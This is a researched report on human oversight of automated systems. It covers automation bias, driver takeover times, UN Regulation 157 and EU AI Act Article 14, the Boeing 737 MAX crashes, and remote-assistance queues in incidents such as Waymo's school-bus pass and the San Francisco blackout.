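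Counts are easier to understand than probabilities. In a 1998 study that Schuler cites, 48 physicians tried to work out how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. They were right in 10% of cases when they received probabilities and 46% when they received counts. An alert that shows the monitor's record might therefore display "3 of the last 50 alerts like this were real" instead of "6%". The physicians had no second task or time limit comparable to a control room's. In Schuler's own experiments, people did two tasks at once, and information about an aid's accuracy helped them adjust only slightly faster.

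### Rare failures after long reliable operation

Operators can also trust a system too much and stop looking for problems because it usually works. Researchers call this complacency. The danger is greatest when failures are so rare that operators get little practice at finding them.

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), a review, describes the lumberjack effect, in which routine performance improves as a system does more of the work, but people become worse at noticing and handling its failures. The name refers to taller trees falling harder.

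People notice and adjust when failures are common. Schuler describes an experiment in which people classified ships with help from an aid whose accuracy changed between 95% and 55%. Their use of the aid fell more when it became less accurate than it rose when it became more accurate. But an operator who sees one missed anomaly a month has much less evidence to learn from than these participants, whose aid was wrong in almost half of cases at its worst.

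One possible remedy is to make operators check some cases even when the monitor has found nothing. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes a version of this for people who defend computer networks. When operators are overloaded, software would handle more alerts automatically but regularly require a person to review a sample. According to the paper, automatic handling could encourage people to approve the software's decisions without thinking. Nobody has yet tested whether the sampling would prevent this.

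### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. An operator makes a commission error by acting on a false alarm, and an omission error by overlooking an anomaly that the monitor missed.

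Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. A system that suggests a likely cause or an action creates more opportunities for automation bias than one that only sounds a chime, because it gives operators more advice to accept.

Much of the recent evidence about trained professionals comes from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, believing that an AI system had suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

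| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions came from the researchers, not a working AI system, and the size of the effect could differ in a hospital.

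Explanations may not help operators judge alerts correctly. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect.

These results seem to conflict with the cry-wolf effect, since the radiologists trusted the system too much and the students partly distrusted theirs. Feedback may explain the difference. The students knew in advance what errors to expect and saw after every trial whether they were right, while the first ten suggestions the radiologists received were all correct. Operators who rarely learn whether an alert was real may therefore trust the system too much or too little, depending on their early experience and what they have heard about it.

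### The school bus in Austin

In the Austin case described earlier, a remote agent's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the order of events.

The bus had stopped to pick up children at about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather. The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles passed the bus before the car sent the agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another passed before the agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and a vehicle behind it followed, bringing the total to six. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its account may change.

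The agent's answer was wrong, but the preliminary facts do not show why. The image may have been unclear, or the agent may have hurried, misunderstood the question or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the road was open. Automation bias is a weak explanation, because the car had stopped and had sent a question that did not suggest an answer. The agent may also have become used to answering "No" to similar questions, but the NTSB's account does not describe the agent's earlier requests.

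The NTSB gives the order of events but does not say that the passing vehicles prompted the car to ask for help. Shepardson (2026) makes that causal claim in a Reuters report, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*.

Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes. It said then that a software issue had contributed to those earlier cases, in which cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then proceeded. In the January case, the agent answered after the car stopped and before it drove off.

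The question's wording may be a weakness, because "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions about the bus and the signals would have let the software compare each answer with what the car's sensors had detected.

The software could also treat the answer as evidence instead of an instruction. Suppose a car's own software puts the probability of active signals at 90%, and remote agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If the two make errors independently, the probability that the signals are active after a "No" is

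(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

The car should keep waiting if there is a one-in-three chance that children are boarding. An independent "No" from a second agent would reduce the probability to about 2%, but two agents looking at the same unclear image might make the same mistake. These figures are invented, and the NTSB has not published the car's own estimate.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

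Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, a text updated to July 2026, developers must provide a system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it so that they can detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance
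- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely

These requirements do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The requirements will generally cover systems in use before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

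Many robots and drones will come under other laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk rules do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. It must also take the Act's requirements into account when it makes new aviation rules for AI safety components.

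Some evidence supports the duty concerning automation bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings reduce how much people adopt an AI system's biases. But awareness does not remove the problem. Dixon and colleagues told students that their aid would raise false alarms, and the students still accepted 35% of the false alarms. The study of 457 clinicians also suggests that giving people explanations to interpret may not stop them from following wrong advice.

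The duty to enable people to detect anomalies is harder to meet. The experiments on false alarms suggest that operators need a way to check alerts and enough time to do so. Article 14 does not set a maximum number of alerts, a minimum share of real alerts or a limit on the operator's other work. An operator given a clear display and a stop button might still be too busy to use them well.

The Austin case, though outside EU jurisdiction, shows another limit of these powers. The car had already stopped, and a stop button would not have corrected the agent's mistaken belief about the bus. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, but it has no such requirement for other safety decisions.

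*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. A tester could measure this directly by inserting known anomalies, false alarms and misses into an operator's normal work and recording how often the operator responds appropriately to each. To show with 95% confidence that an operator overlooks fewer than 5% of the inserted anomalies, the operator would have to catch 59 in a row. If the tester inserted all 59 in one shift, the operator would soon expect them, so the result would be a poor guide to performance on a shift with one real anomaly. Spreading them over several months would be more realistic but would delay the result.

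## How much time operators need to take over

An operator who could judge an alert correctly in a minute may have only a few seconds to do it. Most research on how quickly operators can take over concerns drivers of partly automated cars, who receive a takeover request when the car meets a situation it cannot handle. The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the car reaches its limit, such as an obstacle or the end of the lane markings. The takeover time is how long the driver takes to resume control by steering, braking or pressing a button.

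### The steps of a takeover

A takeover has five steps:

1. noticing the request
2. looking at the road
3. understanding what is wrong
4. deciding what to do
5. acting, which includes moving the hands and feet back to the controls

The steps in taking over can overlap. The first movement after a chime is the same whatever the problem, so a driver can reach for the wheel before looking up. Understanding the situation takes longer, because the driver has to find the hazard, check the mirrors and judge how fast other vehicles are moving. A driver may be holding the wheel two seconds after the chime without knowing there is a car alongside.

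The usual measures of take-over time do not show when the driver understands the situation. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists four: the time until the driver's gaze moves, the eyes reach the road, the hands reach the wheel, and the driver intervenes. Several studies count an intervention as soon as the driver turns the wheel by 2° or presses the brake pedal 10% of the way, so a quick swerve in the wrong direction would count as a fast take-over.

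### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group and set of conditions. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers' times vary more than this, because the standard deviation was calculated from averages.

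The shortest and longest times come from very different tasks. In one study, people took 0.87 seconds on average to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared. In another, participants had a one-minute countdown and took 19.8 seconds.

The table shows how much the average changed when researchers varied one condition within a study.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
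| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Reading or watching something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound each rest on five studies or fewer.

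Drivers also took over faster in more urgent situations, averaging 2.25 seconds in the most urgent, such as a collision less than eight seconds away, and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Age had no clear effect, even though older people usually have slower reactions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover times depend largely on how quickly drivers want to respond, and that older drivers may be more cautious.

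Practice makes the published average takeover times shorter than they would be in everyday driving. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people experienced more than one condition, and their second takeover was about one second faster than their first. A driver who gets one takeover request every few months has little such practice.

Holding a device delays drivers partly because they have to put it down. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request. Drivers may still not have been ready once their hands were on the wheel, because processing the request is only part of understanding the traffic.

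The evidence on sleep is weaker because closing one's eyes for an experiment is not the same as sleeping. A person who has just woken up may be groggy for several minutes. Zhang and colleagues give a sleeping driver as an example of extreme delays that averages do not reflect.

Researchers increasingly measure how well people drive after taking over, using measures such as steering, braking, sideways acceleration and the distance left to an obstacle. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites research showing that takeover time alone is a poor guide to safety, because mental load and understanding also affect the quality of a takeover. In some of the studies that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with little time or a high mental load responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. Takeover requests that indicated where the hazard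 was did not shorten takeover times, but they could help drivers choose the right action.

Nearly all the results come from simulators; only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review, reports that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. The direction of an effect, such as the delay caused by holding a phone, is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

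### Why an average is not a safe limit

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton that gives average takeover times for the four most common time budgets.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Share of the budget used |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 38% |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 51% |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 45% |
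| 7 s | 3.04 s | 43% |

Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking control, so the average takeover time partly measures how long they chose to take. If a manufacturer gave drivers seven seconds to take over, measured an average of three, and then cut the time allowed to three, drivers would probably respond faster, but they might skip the checks that had made the takeover safe.

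Slow responses matter more than the average takeover time because they cause the crashes. The naturalistic driving paper cites takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in situations that were not critical, with a long tail of slow responses. Published averages leave out drivers who never responded, so they may not reflect the worst cases.

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres a second, detects a stationary truck 200 metres ahead. The car requests a takeover but keeps its speed until the driver brakes hard, at 8 m/s².

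| Driver brakes after | Distance travelled by then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 83 m | Stops 68 m before the truck |
| 6 s | 167 m | Hits the truck at about 56 km/h |
| 7 s | 194 m | Hits the truck at about 94 km/h |
| 10 s | 278 m without the truck | Has already hit the truck at 100 km/h |

A driver can brake as late as about 5.5 seconds after the request and still avoid the truck. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, about 1 driver in 15 would brake too late, although the average driver would stop with plenty of room. This distribution has a long tail of slow responses, and about 1 driver in 55 would not have responded at all by the time the car reached the truck.

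Giving drivers more time reduces the number who respond too late, but not to zero. With the same distribution, about 1 driver in 370 would still take more than ten seconds. Real drivers might respond faster when they see the truck, but some might be asleep, which the distribution does not account for.

Earlier reviews suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over and that ten seemed adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a general limit, because they cannot tell from their data how likely a crash is. They suggest giving drivers more time, for instance with longer-range sensors, and banning handheld devices where a takeover could be urgent. The time allowed could also vary with the driver, an approach that *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) explores.

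### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires a takeover request, or "transition demand", to combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration. The request must become more insistent within four seconds. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving and may slow down. Its built-in screens must automatically switch away from the driver's other activities, but this doesn't affect a phone in the driver's hand.

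If the driver does not take over, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, stopping with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre normally starts no sooner than ten seconds after the request, but can start immediately after a severe failure. The car should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². If a collision is imminent, the system must take emergency action instead of waiting for the driver. A car that detected the truck in the earlier example would therefore have to brake for it.

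When the car can predict where it will reach its operating limit, such as at the end of the motorway, it must request a takeover early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. The table shows the distance needed if the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
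| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal-risk manoeuvres, according to the regulations database GlobalAutoRegs. As the table shows, a car at the new limit has to plan more than twice as far ahead.

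Newer rules cover vehicles that may have no driver to take over. On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must support their safety claims with a structured argument and evidence, and run a safety management system. GlobalAutoRegs lists the regulation as Regulation 185, with cars, buses and lorries among the vehicles covered.

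### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show what can happen when designers assume that pilots will respond quickly and correctly. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights the sensor in use gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

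According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unintended nose-down movement, counter it at once with the normal controls, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

Boeing tested this assessment in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not get the other alerts the fault would cause. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the pilots got messages that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Ethiopian crew also received a general caution alert.

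The Lion Air captain pulled back on the control column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, about as quickly as Boeing had assumed pilots would react. But the crew did not identify the problem, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes of the flight. On the same aircraft's previous flight, another crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand what was happening. They eventually used two switches to cut off the automatic nose-down commands, and landed safely.

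Knowing about the switches was not always enough. The Ethiopian crew discussed them, and flight data suggest the crew used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The data also suggest the switches were on again when MCAS last commanded the nose down, shortly before the crash.

According to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a typical response in Boeing's simulator took about four seconds, but one test pilot took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that it told the FAA. The committee also cites an international review that found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on pilots' recognition and reaction times, and questioned whether the guidance's three-second reaction time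 was appropriate.

Another alert, AOA DISAGREE, should have warned pilots that the readings from the two angle sensors differed. Business Jet Traveler reports that Boeing had not enabled it correctly and that it did not work on about 80% of the 737 MAX fleet. The alert would have pointed the crews to the fault behind the other alerts, though it would not have told them how to stop MCAS. Because the alert did not appear, the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight also could not report it to the engineers who checked the aircraft before the crash.

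In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, which come down to four changes:

- Boeing and other manufacturers should consider every alert that a fault could cause before assuming that pilots will respond immediately and correctly. They should then improve designs, procedures or training where needed.
- The FAA should alert foreign regulators to the problem.
- It should develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and require manufacturers to use them.
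- It should set standards for cockpit tools that show pilots which action is most urgent when several alerts occur together, and then require such tools.

In November 2018, between the two crashes and before these recommendations, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to leave the switches off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crash four months later shows the limits of relying on a written procedure. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once per event, and made the AOA DISAGREE alert work on all the aircraft. The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020.

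Wider changes took longer. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in effect since September 2024, standardises how manufacturers assess the safety of aircraft systems. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, which replaced the guidance the NTSB had criticised, has sections on flight crew action and on justifying assumptions. Neither document makes it easier to predict how long a confused crew will take to respond.

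### Handing over or stopping first

A system can avoid depending on a fast response by making itself safe before it asks for help. In the truck example, suppose the car starts braking gently, at 2 m/s², as soon as it asks for help. It would stop after 193 metres, just short of the truck, even if nobody responded. A driver who took over after seven seconds would be travelling at 50 km/h with 55 metres left, enough to stop comfortably. The same delay caused a crash at 94 km/h when the car kept its speed.

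Stopping first makes false alarms a bigger problem. The hypothetical monitor described earlier raises about 18 an hour, and a car that stopped for each one would be useless and a danger to traffic behind it. Slowing down while the driver or a second monitor checks the alert would reduce this problem. The car also needs a safe place to stop, which rules out a level crossing and makes a motorway lane a poor choice.

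A driverless car with a remote operator often has no practical option but to stop and then ask for help, because the operator may need time to connect and study the images. Stopping also creates queues of vehicles when several cars need help at once. Extra time does not guarantee a correct answer, as the remote agent's mistake about the school bus in Austin showed.

An airliner cannot stop in the air, so its designers have to give pilots time in other ways, such as limiting how much the automation can do before they understand the problem. The redesigned MCAS can no longer push the nose down further than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column, so a crew that has not yet identified the fault can still keep the aircraft level.

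## One operator supervising many machines

When a driverless car stops and requests help, an operator must be free to respond. Companies usually have each remote operator serve many machines, which works well as long as the machines need help at different times.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can serve. It depends on how long each machine runs unaided, which researchers call neglect time, and how long each intervention takes:

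fan-out = neglect time / intervention time + 1

If a robot runs for 29.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, the fan-out is 60, because the operator can help 59 others before the first one needs help again. This is an upper limit because it leaves the operator no rest and assumes that two robots never need help at the same time.

*A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that remote interventions per robot delivery in Seoul fell to about one-eighth of the original figure over two years. One operator could then supervise more than 20 robots, up from two or three. The formula predicts a fan-out of 16 to 24 if deliveries and interventions take as long as before.

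The formula leaves out the time a machine waits before the operator notices it and works out what is happening. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added these waits to a simulation of drones. The predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system, where operators stepped in only for exceptions, this loss of awareness cut capacity by 36%.

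### How a queue grows

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though some of the vehicles would have been parked or charging. Waymo does not publish how often its cars send requests for help, so the request rates below are invented.

Suppose all 3,000 vehicles are on the road and each makes one 30-second request every half hour. The agents then receive 100 requests a minute, which keeps 50 of them busy on average. If the requests arrive at random, the standard formula for call centres (Erlang C) predicts that only about one in 200 will have to wait.

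This depends on the agents sharing the work. If each agent served a fixed group of 43 cars, about 70% of requests would arrive while that agent was busy, even with the same total workload. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo describes a shared pool, in which an agent who finishes one request becomes available to any car that needs an agent with that type of training.

The 70 agents can answer at most 140 requests a minute. If the request rate triples to 300 a minute, the backlog at first grows by about 160 requests a minute. The growth then slows because waiting cars make no new requests. The table shows the length at which the queue would level off.

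| Request rate compared with normal | Requests a minute at first | Cars waiting | Wait per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1.5 times | 150 | 180 | 1 minute |
| 2 times | 200 | 870 | 6 minutes |
| 3 times | 300 | 1,550 | 11 minutes |

Cars hardly wait at the original request rate, but if requests double, more than a quarter of the fleet is standing still. Delays also continue after a surge ends. If the rate tripled for only ten minutes, about 1,000 cars would be waiting when it returned to normal, and the agents would need another 18 minutes to clear the queue.

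These figures assume that every car stops until an agent answers, but according to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent replies. The queue becomes dangerous when cars cannot resolve requests without an agent.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a human agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

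Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission gives the fullest account. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable problems with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and agents took longer to reply. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited for replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or recalling them to depots.

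Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Spread evenly over the six hours from noon, that is about 20 crossings a minute. Ten agents could have handled a 30-second request for every crossing, so the number alone does not explain the backlog. The requests must have come in a burst, taken much longer to answer, or needed agents with particular training. Waymo has not published the figures that would show which of these happened.

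Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. By the commission's definition, they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that the cars ended more than 96% of them by driving on. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled, apparently confusing stops with vehicles.

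SFCTA also reports that staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one call took 53 minutes to reach a person. The wait delayed dispatchers who could have told Waymo which cars to move first.

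Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. In the hypothetical queue above, even a ten-minute delay would leave about 1,000 cars waiting.

The order in which agents answer requests may also matter. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than a shortage of agents alone would have. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to answer the request from the car in front before the car behind it could move. A system that handles each car separately would not account for this.

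Waymo has since made two changes to address the queue. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which reduces the number of requests by giving the cars more context, since a dark signal is unusual on a normal day but expected in a blackout. However, this may make a car proceed more readily at a dark intersection where something else is wrong, such as a fallen power line.

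### When one cause affects many machines

A shared pool of operators works because one car's problem usually has nothing to do with another's. With 3,000 independent cars, the total demand for help stays fairly steady. A blackout, flood or faulty software update causes problems across the fleet, so many cars need help at once.

A fault in the company's own system can also stop many vehicles at once. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped simultaneously in Wuhan, some on overpasses, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

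An event that makes many cars need help at once can also cut them off from that help. Smith notes that if a power cut also took down wireless networks, no agent could reach the cars, however many were on duty. In San Francisco, Waymo had started recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, which could damage roads, signals and communications together.

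Employing extra agents for events this rare is expensive, but companies can instead reduce the number of machines that need help. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when they are overloaded. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that safety not depend on getting a reply, so a truck that got none would, for example, pull off the motorway. City streets have fewer places to stop, and a hundred cars pulling over at once would soon fill them.

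### Alarm floods in process plants

Operators at refineries and chemical plants faced this problem decades earlier. One fault, such as a failed pump, changes pressures, flows and temperatures throughout a plant, and each change can set off its own alarm. Engineers call the result an alarm flood.

Two documents set the usual limits: EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a US standard.

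| Alarms per operator in 10 minutes | How the guidance treats them |
|---|---|
| About 1 | Very likely to be acceptable as a long-term average |
| About 2 | The most an operator can manage as a long-term average |
| More than 10 | An alarm flood, under ISA-18.2 |
| More than 100 | Excessive even just after a major upset, under EEMUA 191; operators will probably stop using the alarms |

The invented monitor from earlier sections raises about 18 false alarms an hour, or three every ten minutes, so a single machine with that monitor would already exceed the manageable rate. Each agent in the invented Waymo queue answers about 14 requests in ten minutes on a normal day. That rate would be a flood in a refinery, but an agent's request is one short question, while a plant alarm may require a diagnosis. Plant alarm limits therefore do not transfer directly to remote assistance.

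The explosion that injured 26 people at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 shows that a flood of alarms can hide a fault. After lightning disturbed the plant, a valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up in a vessel behind it. The UK Health and Safety Executive found in its 1997 report that two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, or about 125 per operator in ten minutes.

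The alarms included signs of the real problem, but the operators could not pick them out. Priority labels did not help much because the plant's designers had given high priority to 87% of its 2,040 alarms.

### Grouping, suppressing and ranking alerts

**Grouping by cause** can combine many alerts into one. If 200 cars report dark traffic signals in the same district, an operator could see a single alert, "probable blackout, 200 cars", and make one decision for all the cars. But that decision could be wrong for a car that has stopped because a firefighter is waving it back. Grouping only alerts from the same vehicle, as suggested earlier, avoids this error but would leave the operator with 200 alerts. A compromise is to group the cars but separate any whose sensors also detect something that a blackout does not explain.

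**Suppression** removes alerts that a known event should cause. When a pump stops, for instance, plant software can silence the low-flow alarms downstream. If a pipe there is also leaking, the operator loses the alarm that would have revealed the leak. Designers can reduce this risk by suppressing alarms only for the expected values and only for a limited time, so that an alarm returns if the flow stays low after the pump restarts.

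**Priority queues** put urgent requests first, so other requests wait longer. Suppose the 70 agents, who can answer 140 requests a minute, receive 120 urgent requests and 60 routine ones each minute. They can answer only 20 of the routine ones, so the routine backlog grows by 40 a minute. A real anomaly that the software has labelled routine may wait until the surge ends. Raising a request's priority as it waits prevents this, but eventually puts routine requests ahead of new urgent ones.

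All three methods rely on software to judge what an alert means before a person sees it. They work best when the cause is familiar, but the cause of a contextual anomaly is often unfamiliar. The regular sampling described earlier could catch some of what they hide, although it takes time when operators have least to spare. Learned alert timing, also described earlier, avoids part of the problem by sending fewer unhelpful requests.

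### Fatigue and divided attention

Some of the best-known figures on alert volume come from security operations centres, where analysts watch computer networks for attacks. *Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), a survey published by the ACM, links fatigue to the number of alerts and the large share that are false. In a 2023 poll of 2,000 analysts by Vectra AI, a security company, teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, and analysts said they could not deal with 67% of them.

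These are analysts' own estimates, and Vectra sells software meant to reduce the problem. They measure overload, since alerts may go unopened because of understaffing as much as fatigue. They do not show how many of the ignored alerts were real attacks, or whether analysts judged later alerts less carefully than earlier ones.

Many "false" alerts occur because the software lacks context. Analysts surveyed and interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) attributed most of their false alarms to behaviour that the software had detected correctly but that was legitimate in their organisation. A large transfer of files at midnight may be theft in one company and a routine backup in another. Giving the software a record of scheduled backups would reduce such alerts, whereas improving its detection of large transfers would not.

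Operators who supervise several robots must look away from the others to look at one. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked people's eyes as they watched videos of two robots, each with three camera views, and then asked them to explain why they had looked from one view to another. Some patterns were common, but others varied between people and between scenarios, so a layout that suits one operator may distract another. The study tested an annotation tool with only two robots, so it does not show how many events people would miss with 20.

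Waymo's agents do not have to watch cars constantly, because they see a car only when it requests help. But they must then make sense of an unfamiliar scene each time. According to Waymo's letter, agents work shifts of about nine hours, and the company measures them on both correctness and handling time. These goals conflict during a surge in requests, because a slower, more careful answer keeps the other cars in the queue waiting longer.

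### Whether companies should publish request rates

The companies argue that remote assistance is a backup and that outsiders mistake it for remote driving. Waymo's agents give the car advice, which it can reject, but do not steer it. Its cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed alone, so Waymo considers the raw number of requests a poor measure of how well they drive. It also says that request rates and staffing ratios are trade secrets that would help competitors.

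*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that the public needs to know how often people intervene to judge how autonomous and risky the cars are. All seven companies the office asked refused to disclose this. The report also questions whether cars reliably reject bad advice, citing a Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin after an agent gave it a wrong answer.

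Waymo is right that a count of requests would mix trivial questions with serious ones. But the requests that caused trouble in San Francisco were precautionary, and the cars still blocked streets while they waited. It would be more informative to report how many requests leave a car standing in traffic and how long replies take in the busiest hour. Waymo's stoppage data for the blackout show that such disclosure is possible. The company first withheld the number as confidential, then published it three weeks later, while maintaining that its regular reports are confidential.

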